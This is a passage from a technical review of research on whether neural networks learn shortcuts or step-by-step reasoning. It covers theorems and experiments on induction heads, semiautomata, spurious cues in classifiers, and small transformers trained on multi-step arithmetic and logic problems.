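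*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) removes part of this limitation. It analyses a two-layer network under ordinary gradient training on the logistic loss, without the linear approximation. The intended signal is XOR, meaning whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to combine them. When a spurious cue is also present and is as strong as possible, the network comes to rely on it and suppresses the learning of XOR, even with just enough data to learn XOR on its own. The network also retains the cue, and it splits into separate parts for the cue and the signal. This setup is closer to a choice between a shortcut and reasoning, since the right answer depends on putting two facts together, but it still covers only one combination in a network with one hidden layer.

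### Copying by position or by content

The analysis of starvation takes the strengths of the two features as given. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the training data determine those strengths. Their model is a single transformer layer. It uses attention, which means that each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. Training adjusts how the weights depend on what appears at each position.

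In the copying task, a special token, the trigger, appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and the model has to repeat after the second trigger whatever token followed the first. In the training data, ℓ random tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the copied token and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the token to copy is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. The model can learn to copy position 5 when there is a trigger at position 9, or in general to copy position ℓ + 2 when the second trigger is at 2ℓ + 3. It can also learn to find the earlier trigger and copy the token right after it, using a mechanism called an induction head.

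Both methods are right on every training sequence. They differ when the two stretches of random tokens have unequal lengths. If the first stretch, before the first trigger, has one token and the second has five, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the token to copy is at position 3. The positional method still copies the token at position 5.

Kawata and colleagues found that the choice depends on how varied the distances in the training data are. They measure this with the max-sum ratio. If q_ℓ is the probability of distance ℓ, then

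R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where the maximum and the sum run over all distances in the training data. If there is only one distance, R is 1. If the distances are spread uniformly from 10 to 19, the largest term is in proportion to 1/10 and the sum to 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19, or about 0.72, so R is about 0.14. From 100 to 109 the ten terms are almost equal, and R is about 0.10.

The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/n, where n is the number of different triggers. Below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly whatever the two distances are, as long as the sequence fits within the maximum length. Above the upper threshold, it fails on some sequences. The theorem doesn't cover values of R between the thresholds or give the thresholds' exact values. A similar result holds for a large but finite training set.

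The attention weights after training show why. Each training sequence strengthens one positional association and one content association. With ℓ = 3 the positional association is "from position 9, look at position 5", and with ℓ = 4 it is "from position 11, look at position 6". The content association is "from this trigger, look for what follows the same trigger", which is the same for both sequences if they share a trigger. Varied distances therefore divide the positional signal among many weak associations without dividing the content signal. The factor 1/ℓ appears because attention starts out spread evenly over the whole sequence, so the right token gets a smaller share in a longer sequence and the training signal is weaker.

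More triggers have the opposite effect, because each trigger needs its own content association while positional associations don't depend on the trigger. In the simplified formula Kawata and colleagues use to explain the theorem, the strongest positional association is about n × R times as strong as a content association.

| Distances in training | R | Position relative to content, 2 triggers | Position relative to content, 10 triggers |
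|---|---|---|---|
| One distance only | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
| 10 to 19 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 100 to 109 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

One of their experiments matches the first two rows. With two triggers and a distance of 3 in every sequence, the trained weights had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker content signal. When the distances ranged from 3 to 8, the content signal was the stronger of the two.

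Widening the range of distances is an inefficient way to lower R if the range includes very short ones. With a uniform spread starting at 1, the data need 12,367 different distances to bring R down to 0.1. They need 17 if the spread starts at 10, and 11 if it starts at 100. But longer sequences take more compute, since the compute for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues worked out which mixture brings R down to 1/n with the least compute. It uses only distances from 1 to n, with probabilities proportional to the distance. For four triggers, 10% of sequences have distance 1, 20% have distance 2, 30% have distance 3 and 40% have distance 4.

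This proves one case of Pope's argument that training strengthens a circuit more when more examples share it. With a single distance, though, all the examples share the positional method too, and if there are several triggers, training strengthens that method more than the other. So for this task, whether training favours the shortcut depends on the data, even though both methods fit the data perfectly.

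Varied data don't remove every shortcut. Variety helps here because it breaks the shortcut into pieces that don't support each other. But counting town names is one rule that applies to every route, whether the van makes three stops or thirty, so adding routes of different lengths would strengthen counting as well as following. The data would have to vary in a way that makes counting fail, for instance by including texts whose remarks are about a town in mid-route.

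The proof covers one layer and one gradient step for each of two weight matrices, starting from zero, with large step sizes. It therefore shows which method training favours at first, but doesn't establish whether longer training would replace one with the other. It also assumes that each position has its own separate code and that the number of triggers is small compared with the vocabulary. Most importantly, Kawata and colleagues supply the identity of the previous token along with each token. A normal transformer has to learn to do this in an earlier layer before an induction head can work, so the theorem compares the shortcut with an induction head that has already been given part of what it would normally have to learn.

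They also trained a three-layer transformer in the standard way, updating all its weights together. Greater variety again led to better copying on unequal distances and fewer positional errors, although the change was more gradual. So the trend holds without the simplifications, at least in a small network with one trigger. Copying by content is only a single lookup, comparable to following one leg of the van's route. The theorem does not cover whether training would chain several lookups together.

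### Exact shortcuts through long computations

Chaining is where the contrast between a shortcut and a correct method starts to break down. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu and colleagues studied semiautomata, which are machines with a finite number of states. At every step the machine reads an input σ and moves to a new state by a fixed rule,

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and two inputs, "press" and "leave alone". The obvious way to find the state after T inputs is to compute the state after each one in turn. A transformer that handles one input per layer this way needs T layers.

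Liu and colleagues prove that far fewer layers are enough. Each input acts as a function that maps every possible current state to a next state. A network can combine these functions in pairs without knowing the current state, then combine the results in pairs, so 1,000 inputs take only ten rounds. This works for every semiautomaton, and the width the network needs grows only with the square of the number of states.

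Many semiautomata have even shallower solutions. One layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can add up all the presses in the sequence and the rest of the layer can check whether the total is odd. Another example is a robot in a corridor with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall does nothing. Two layers are enough for any corridor length and sequence length, because the network can find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up the moves since then.

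The general result uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks any semiautomaton into simpler components, roughly as a whole number breaks into primes. For a large class called solvable semiautomata, the components are counters and resettable memories, and the required number of layers doesn't depend on T. However, the required width can grow faster than exponentially with the number of states, which makes the guarantee much less practical.

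Outside this class, a fixed number of layers probably isn't enough. One example is tracking five objects through arbitrary reshuffles. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width and precision can do this for all lengths unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Both are classes of problems that shallow circuits can solve, and researchers generally believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes, so it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

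These results make it harder to use "shortcut" as a criticism, because a network that skips the steps won't necessarily fail on new inputs.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs. Networks with so few layers can't process the inputs one per layer, so any accurate solution they learn will be an exact shortcut. It is remarkable that gradient descent found exact shortcuts, but this isn't evidence that it would choose them over a step-by-step procedure if both were possible.

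### Whether training can find them

The theorems about semiautomata use weights constructed by hand, with no training. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that one such proof shows that a shallow solution can be constructed but leaves open whether a network can learn it. There is reason to doubt that networks can, because the Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees that a semiautomaton can be decomposed into simpler ones but gives no method for finding the decomposition, and some related problems are extremely hard in the worst case.

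Liu and colleagues nevertheless trained networks that reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind for all 19 semiautomata they tried, including reshuffles of five objects. Memorising can't explain this, because a machine with two inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of length 100, and the networks saw at most a million. But these accuracies are for the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell as training went on.

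The loss also helped the networks a good deal by scoring them on the state after every input, so a sequence of 100 inputs included the easier problems of one input, two inputs, and so on. When Liu and colleagues hid some of these states during training on the five-object task, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, but a recurrent network did well no matter how many states they hid.

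*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that including easier examples can make an otherwise impractical task learnable. The task is to follow a chain that alternates k reshuffles given in the text with k hidden ones that the network has to store in its weights. Similarly, if a text says that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, the reader can work out which day John plays only by already knowing that quarterbacks play football. Slightly more than log₂ k layers are enough to represent the whole chain. But if all training examples involve the full chain, any method that learns from statistical averages over the data, as gradient descent broadly does, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If the data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent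 can learn the task with data and computation that grow only polynomially. The short chains can come first, or all lengths can be mixed together.

This makes precise the worry about reachability that Hubinger and colleagues raised about search. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) reports the same obstacle in practice. Transformers could not learn long sequences of five-object reshuffles directly, so training had to start with sequences of length 2 and keep doubling the length.

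Written steps can help a model learn, as easy examples can. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track reshuffles if the training data include each state. This includes reshuffles that a fixed-depth network probably can't handle in a single forward pass.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied what happens when the written steps are later removed. They trained transformers on counters that reset to zero at some number n, with 15 to 25 inputs. Networks that saw only the final state in training failed, while those that wrote out every state succeeded. When the experimenters then removed the written states a few at a time, four-layer networks often learned to answer correctly without them, and one-layer networks sometimes did too.

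Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a result for a task in which the network must learn which k of d input bits matter and whether an odd number of those are on. With 25 bits of which 12 matter, there are about 5.2 million possible sets. A set with even one wrong bit predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so the network gets no signal that it is getting close. Written steps remove this difficulty by giving the answer for the first relevant bit, then for the first two, and so on, which leaves at most 25 candidates at each step. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the steps and then, as the steps are removed from the training data, learn to answer in a single pass. Here too, part of the solution is supplied, because the component that distinguishes odd totals from even ones is fixed in advance.

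The experiments with counters come closer to testing preference than those of Liu and colleagues. Some of the networks had 25 layers for 25 inputs, enough to compute one state per layer. But for a given number of weights, the deep networks absorbed the steps less often than shallow, wide ones. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation spreads across the width of the network instead of running step by step through its layers. That is plausible, but deep networks may simply be harder to train.

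As the networks stopped writing the states, they became faster but less accurate on inputs with an unusual total, whereas networks that kept writing the states lost little accuracy. The light switch shows how an exact shortcut can have this weakness. If each of 100 inputs has a 50% chance of being a press, the total number of presses is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. If the chance of a press rises to 80%, the typical total is 80, and a total that high turns up in only about one training sequence in two billion. A network that adds up presses therefore almost certainly never had a chance to learn whether 80 is even. Stepping through the states avoids this problem because the network only has to learn that a press changes the state.

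Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in their transformers, whose accuracy on the switch fell as the chance of a press moved away from a half. Accuracy stayed perfect when they trained the transformers to write out the states and to attend mainly to recent tokens.

No general theory yet predicts which procedure a model will learn when several are available. Li and colleagues found signs that some of their models use pairwise joining and that others use a variant that first works out whether the reshuffles amount to an odd or even number of swaps. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats it as an open question when gradient training leads transformers to algebraic shortcuts like those from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, and when it leads them to combine the inputs one after another or in pairs.

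## Experiments with classifiers offered two cues

Researchers test which cue ordinary networks use by training a classifier on data in which two cues each predict the label, then giving it inputs where the cues disagree, like the delivery texts with remarks about a mid-route town. Most of what researchers know about shortcut learning comes from these experiments.

### Perfect cues that networks ignored

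Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which some cues need a more complicated boundary than others to separate the classes. In one dataset, each input is a list of 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to get every label right. To test which numbers a trained network used, they replaced a number in each test input with the number at the same position in another input picked at random, which breaks its link with the label.

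Scrambling the first number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 others changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Four standard image networks also relied on a single cue after training on 50,000 images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. They used only the digit. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard for them.

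These cues fit the data equally well, so the results are evidence about inductive bias. Shah and colleagues also tested a version in which the easy cue was less predictive than the hard ones. The first number was uninformative for 10% of inputs, so a network relying on it could reach only 95% accuracy, while each of the other numbers, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. The networks still used only the first number. They scored about 95% on new inputs but 98% or more on the training set, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions. An extensive search over training settings didn't help. On these datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on adversarially altered inputs made networks use the harder cues.

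### Word overlap

The best-known case in language is from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually does follow if all its words appear in the first. But "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", although the words overlap completely. McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS, with 10,000 examples for each of three such rules of thumb. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its examples.

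"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four were nearly perfect where the shortcut gave the right answer, but they mostly scored below 10% where it gave the wrong one, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI examples but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. It could probably tell subjects from objects, since other work had found that it handled subject–verb agreement well.

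HANS provides weaker evidence about inductive bias than the experiments with bands, because the training data did little to discourage the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Those 261 make up about one in 1,500 training examples. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could handle them with another rule of thumb. When the experimenters added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But the new data could also teach new shortcuts. When the additions included passive sentences only in examples where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, BERT got every passive example wrong where it did follow.

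BERT still relies on word overlap after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that it scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads. The paper's method, which searches for shortcuts and then trains the model to depend on them less, raised accuracy on those HANS examples to 54.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point. The improved HANS score is still only roughly what guessing would achieve, and results varied widely between runs.

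### Availability and predictiveness

In the experiments with bands, "simple" means few cuts, but one cue can be easier than another in other ways. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability mainly by making a cue larger in the input (amplification), and also by passing a cue through random network layers that the classifier has to undo.

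Each dataset had 3,200 training examples. The core cue was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more accurate, but it was more available. Since neither cue was perfect, even an ideal classifier would use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied more heavily on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more than on the core cue even though it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

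They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Let a be a cue's amplification, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A more available shortcut s outweighs the core cue c if

a_s × μ_s > a_c × μ_c

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 60% of the time has a μ of about 0.25. Training therefore favours the weaker cue if it is just over five times as large in the input. This comparison gives only the direction of the bias. In the theorem, the difference between the cues first appears in a ninth derivative, so evidence about the size of the bias has to come from the experiments.

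In an artificial test, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. In photographs, the background is highly available because it covers so many pixels. Hermann and colleagues tested its influence with Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds in which most water birds appear in front of water. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking it or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds against a background unusual for their type.

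### When the stable cue settles the label

In many of these tasks a perfect cue is present. A photograph of a person shows whether their hair is blond, so using their gender as well adds nothing. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why networks use the shortcut anyway. (Cross-entropy is another name for the usual loss.)

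Their main example is a linear model with 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input is the stable cue, which is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. Another is a shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples. The remaining 298 are random noise. After training, the model got every training example right but scored below 40% on a test set in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The training loss was about one billionth, so training had not got stuck.

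The explanation depends on the margin, which is how far the output is on the right side of zero. When a linear model can separate the data perfectly, gradient training with this loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using the stable cue alone requires a weight of 1, which contributes 1 to that sum. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce the same output, which contributes 0.01, but it gets the exceptions wrong.

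The model can also correct the exceptions with small weights. Suppose there are ten, and each has a private mark of size 10 that no other example has. Relying on the shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, and a weight of 0.2 on its mark adds 2. The squared weights on the ten marks sum to 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. Including the shortcut brings the total to 0.41, less than half the total for the stable cue. The solution with the smallest total is a mixture in which the shortcut supplies 71% of the output on ordinary examples and the stable cue 29%. A new exception has no mark that the model has learned, so its margin is 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42, and the model gets it wrong. In the actual experiment, the noise serves as the marks, because each example has its own random pattern of 298 numbers.

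A model can prefer the shortcut even when a perfect solution exists and the data contain exceptions to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found a similar pattern in real image classifiers, which often reached perfect training accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails but did consistently poorly on new images from those groups.

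This seems to conflict with the finding that linear models have almost no shortcut bias. The difference probably arises because Hermann's group used two imperfect cues, so no linear model could separate the classes. The loss then has a single best balance between the cues, and a linear model can reach it. With a perfect cue, many solutions separate the training data, and training favours those with smaller weights.

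Puli and colleagues argue that an early preference for simple features can't explain their example, where both cues are linear, and that a key assumption in the theory of gradient starvation doesn't hold there. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when the loss penalises large margins, so margins don't fully explain the preference either. In their model, examples cluster around the shortcut's values. The network learns cues tied to larger clusters faster, and those cues keep more influence after training, because examples vary within each cluster.

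### Other losses, more data and larger models

If margins are part of the problem, a loss that discourages unequal margins should help. In the linear example, when there are fewer weights than training examples, only the model that uses just the stable cue gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues tried several such losses, including the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed for a different reason. They tested them on Waterbirds, on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a person is blond and the shortcut is gender, and on CivilComments, where the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

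In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) changed the objective more radically, training models to predict the whole input from the label. These models classify a new input by selecting the label that makes it most probable. A model that had learned only the background would still predict the bird's pixels badly, so it could lower its loss by learning about the bird.

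The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it classifies worst. None of these models used information about the shortcut in training or in choosing settings.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puli and colleagues, usual loss | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| The same, with a penalty on large outputs | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
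| Li and colleagues, usual classifier | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, predicting inputs from labels | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% |

Both changes helped on all three datasets, so reliance on shortcuts depends partly on the loss and isn't a fixed property of gradient training. But accuracy was still far from perfect. The generative models also had a different architecture from the usual classifiers, and on CivilComments their ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The two baselines for Waterbirds differ by 37 points, more than the gain from the output penalty, so we can learn little about the effect of the loss alone by comparing studies.

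More data can help if the shortcut sometimes fails, because its errors take more bits to record as examples accumulate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the learner minimises the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to record the labels it fails to predict. Suppose labels have two values and a shortcut is wrong 5% of the time. Recording its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong, its total stays shorter however many examples there are. They also predict that extra data can sometimes do harm, by leading the learner to adopt a complex but unreliable cue.

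Scale seems less effective than one might hope. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models that connect images with text to see how their design related to worst-group performance, and concluded that scaling alone does not mitigate bias enough.

Pretraining a model on a large body of general data can reverse the preference, because how easy a cue is to use depends on what the network has already learned. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained language models on 20 tasks in which a grammatical property and a surface property, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the", both predicted the label. The models could represent the grammatical properties after little pretraining, but needed far more to prefer them. RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred them with some regularity, while models pretrained on a billion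 words or fewer mostly didn't. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that models pretrained on small collections of text still mostly prefer surface cues, although a few with modified architectures or training orders strongly preferred grammatical ones on some tasks.

### Whether this extends to reasoning

None of these classifiers had to choose between a shortcut and a chain of steps. Recognising a truck takes more processing than recognising a digit, but it doesn't involve finding one answer and using it to look up the next. HANS comes closer, because the model has to work out who did what to whom, but that is still far from a chain of several lookups. The experiments therefore show that training favours easily extracted features. The conclusion that it also disfavours reasoning assumes that a result the network must compute behaves like a less available cue, which the network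 learns later, or perhaps never if a shortcut has already reduced the loss.

In one experiment in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), the label depends on whether an odd or even number of ten particular bits are on. No smaller set of those bits gives any information about the label. The shortcut is the same calculation on four other bits, and it agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The networks learned the shortcut first, and took longer to learn the ten-bit calculation than they did without it. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays.

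However, the delay wasn't permanent. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, then once the network has learned to use it as well as possible, the push towards the core calculation falls to

4λ(1 − λ)

of what it would be without the shortcut. This is 36% when λ is 0.9, 4% when it is 0.99, and zero when the shortcut is always right. Even at 0.99, the networks eventually learned the ten-bit calculation perfectly. They had an unlimited supply of new examples, so they couldn't get the exceptions right by memorising them. This probably explains much of the difference from the networks of Shah and colleagues, which had a fixed training set and never moved to the better cue. Qiu and colleagues found that the delay also led to worse results when data were limited.

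The later proof about XOR fits this picture. Its theorem applies only when exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* found that networks could learn XOR if exceptions were common enough. In an idealised version with a single neuron, XOR grows at a rate proportional to

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

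where λ is now the fraction of exceptions. Going from 10% exceptions to 1% makes this about four times slower, and going to 0.1% makes it almost 30 times slower.

These results support the assumption that networks learn computed cues later, but not that a shortcut permanently prevents them from doing so. They also suggest that the number of inputs to combine is a poor measure of difficulty. Qiu and colleagues tested "staircase" functions, in which learning a part of the calculation that uses few bits improves the score and makes the next part easier to learn. Networks learn these much faster than odd-or-even calculations on the same number of bits. With a 14-bit staircase as the core cue and a 7-bit one as the shortcut, the networks learned both at the same time. Difficulty seems to depend more on whether each part of a computation reduces the loss as the network learns it, as Hubinger and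 colleagues argued for search.

The test is incomplete because a network with one hidden layer can do all of these calculations by combining the bits in parallel. But to follow the van, the network must find the first stop before it can look up the second leg, unless it joins legs in pairs.

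## Transformers trained from scratch on multi-step problems

Researchers have also trained small transformers on problems that consist almost entirely of a chain of steps. They generate the training data themselves, so they know which shortcuts the data allow and which questions the network has already seen. In most of these experiments, the loss depends only on the final answer, which the network has to produce in a single forward pass. Whether a network learned to work through the steps often depended on small changes to the data or the architecture.

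### Arithmetic in order and out of order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2, a small language model, on problems such as

a = 3 + 2, b = 7 − a, b = ?

Each step after the first combines the previous result with a new number by addition or subtraction. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 22 + 1 gives 0 and every number fits in one token. The training problems had one to five steps. Lin and colleagues excluded a problem from the test set if a training problem had the same first two steps, so the network couldn't recall an intermediate result.

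When the steps always came in order, the network solved every new problem of a familiar length. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training included none that long. Activation patching suggested that it computed one result after another. When the researchers changed the numbers in the first two steps, the patched activations had little effect from the third step on unless the second step's result also changed. The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of six tokens, the length of one step, the network lost its ability completely. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step. So gradient training can produce a reasoning-based solution from final answers alone.

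Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on problems with the steps shuffled. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and its accuracy depended heavily on how many steps subtracted a variable. The table shows accuracy on test problems with shuffled steps. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Steps that subtract a variable | 3-step problems | 4-step problems | 5-step problems |
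|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | – | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | – | – | 2% |

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the network chains the numbers together, each with the sign in front of it. In the example above, a is 5, so b is 7 − 5 = 2. Chaining instead gives 7 − 3 + 2 = 6, because the minus sign is applied only to the 3 when it should apply to both the 3 and the 2. If the second step were b = a + 7, chaining would give the correct answer, 3 + 2 + 7 = 12.

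If no step subtracts a variable, the answer is a sum of signed numbers, so the network can ignore the order of the steps and the names of the variables. Subtracting a variable flips the sign of every number that went into it and no others. To find those numbers, the network has to match variable names across the shuffled text. It could then use an exact shortcut, flipping each number's sign once for every later step that subtracts a variable. But this requires working out whether the number of flips is odd or even, which networks are slow to learn.

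With the steps in order, the network doesn't need to match names, because the variable in each step is always the result of the step before. Lin and colleagues count this as a shortcut too. The network does rely on a regularity that may not hold elsewhere, but only to find the right premise, and it still computes and uses every intermediate result. The order also suits the architecture, since a GPT-2 token can attend only to earlier tokens, and in ordered text the result that a step needs has always come earlier. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) found a similar dependence on order in a small transformer tested near the limit of its depth. It reports perfect accuracy on three-step problems but 46.1% on four-step ones, which, according to its theory, the network can solve only if the facts come in a suitable order.

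Chaining numbers did not fit the training data well. A quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so only about 32% of the five-step problems (0.75⁴) had no such step. A network that only chained numbers would get about 35% of five-step problems right, including lucky guesses. The network's failure is evidence that a shortcut can persist even when it often gives wrong answers, if training doesn't find anything better that works on new problems. When Lin and colleagues added every possible order of the steps to the training data, the network soon began to overfit. Because the loss penalised chaining heavily, the failure isn't evidence that training prefers a shortcut when a reasoning-based solution fits equally well.

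### More combinations and hidden cues

With enough data, networks can learn to chain lookups without the help of a fixed order. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In their larger dataset, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for two-step questions, while three-step questions took 200,000 and four-step questions took 2 million. The network was only 6% accurate with 1 million four-step questions, but reached 100% with 2 million.

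This dataset has 16 million possible four-step questions and the network had seen only an eighth of them, so it can't have been relying on memorised answers. Probes and patching showed that it found the people in the chain in order, each in a deeper layer than the last. The network needed so much data mainly because the relations can be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues used the same first two relations in every question, 20,000 four-step questions were enough. Training on easier questions first also reduced the data needed, although the amount still grew quickly with the number of steps.

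More varied data don't help if the task itself creates the shortcut. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asks whether another statement about Alice follows. The answer takes up to six steps of deduction. Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every such puzzle, which showed that the architecture was capable of it.

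Zhang and colleagues generated training puzzles in two ways. One method draws the rules at random and then works out which statements are true. The other first decides which statements are true and then draws rules that agree with those decisions. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set. After training on puzzles from the first method, BERT got 95.5% of new six-step puzzles from that method right, but only 57.3% of those from the second. Training on puzzles from both methods didn't solve the problem, because accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the second method.

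One cue that BERT used was the number of rules. An extra rule can make another statement provable but can't make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with more rules. With the first method, the answer was "true" for 93% of the puzzles that had 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues chose the training puzzles so that the number of rules barely predicted the answer, accuracy on six-step puzzles from the second method rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But there are many such cues, and removing several together is impractical. They would have had to generate at least 56 times as many puzzles to balance the answers for just one combination of number of facts, number of rules and average rule length.

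Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but their results would also fit if it had learned part of the procedure. When trained on puzzles from the first method, BERT solved 96% of three-step puzzles from the second, and its accuracy collapsed only on longer ones. It may have deduced what it could in a few steps and used cues for the rest. When trained on puzzles from the second method, it did worse, solving only 67% of one-step puzzles from the first.

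### Using the same layers again

In the weights that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand, every layer after the first is identical and performs one step of deduction. In ordinary training, the model has to learn this step separately in each layer. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, uses the same weights in every layer, so once it has learned a step it can repeat it.

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared the two architectures on a task called LEGO. (*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* used the same family of tasks for its proof about written steps.) In the version they used most, each symbol has one of two values. The first clause gives one symbol's value, and every other clause defines a new symbol as the same as an earlier one or its opposite. The clauses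 are then shuffled. The network has to find the value of every symbol, which gives it more guidance than a final answer alone would.

BERT and ALBERT both learned to solve sequences of four clauses perfectly. On sequences of six clauses, BERT's accuracy on the fifth and sixth symbols was about 50%, no better than guessing, while ALBERT generalised to them. The longer text alone can't explain BERT's failure, since ALBERT processed the same text.

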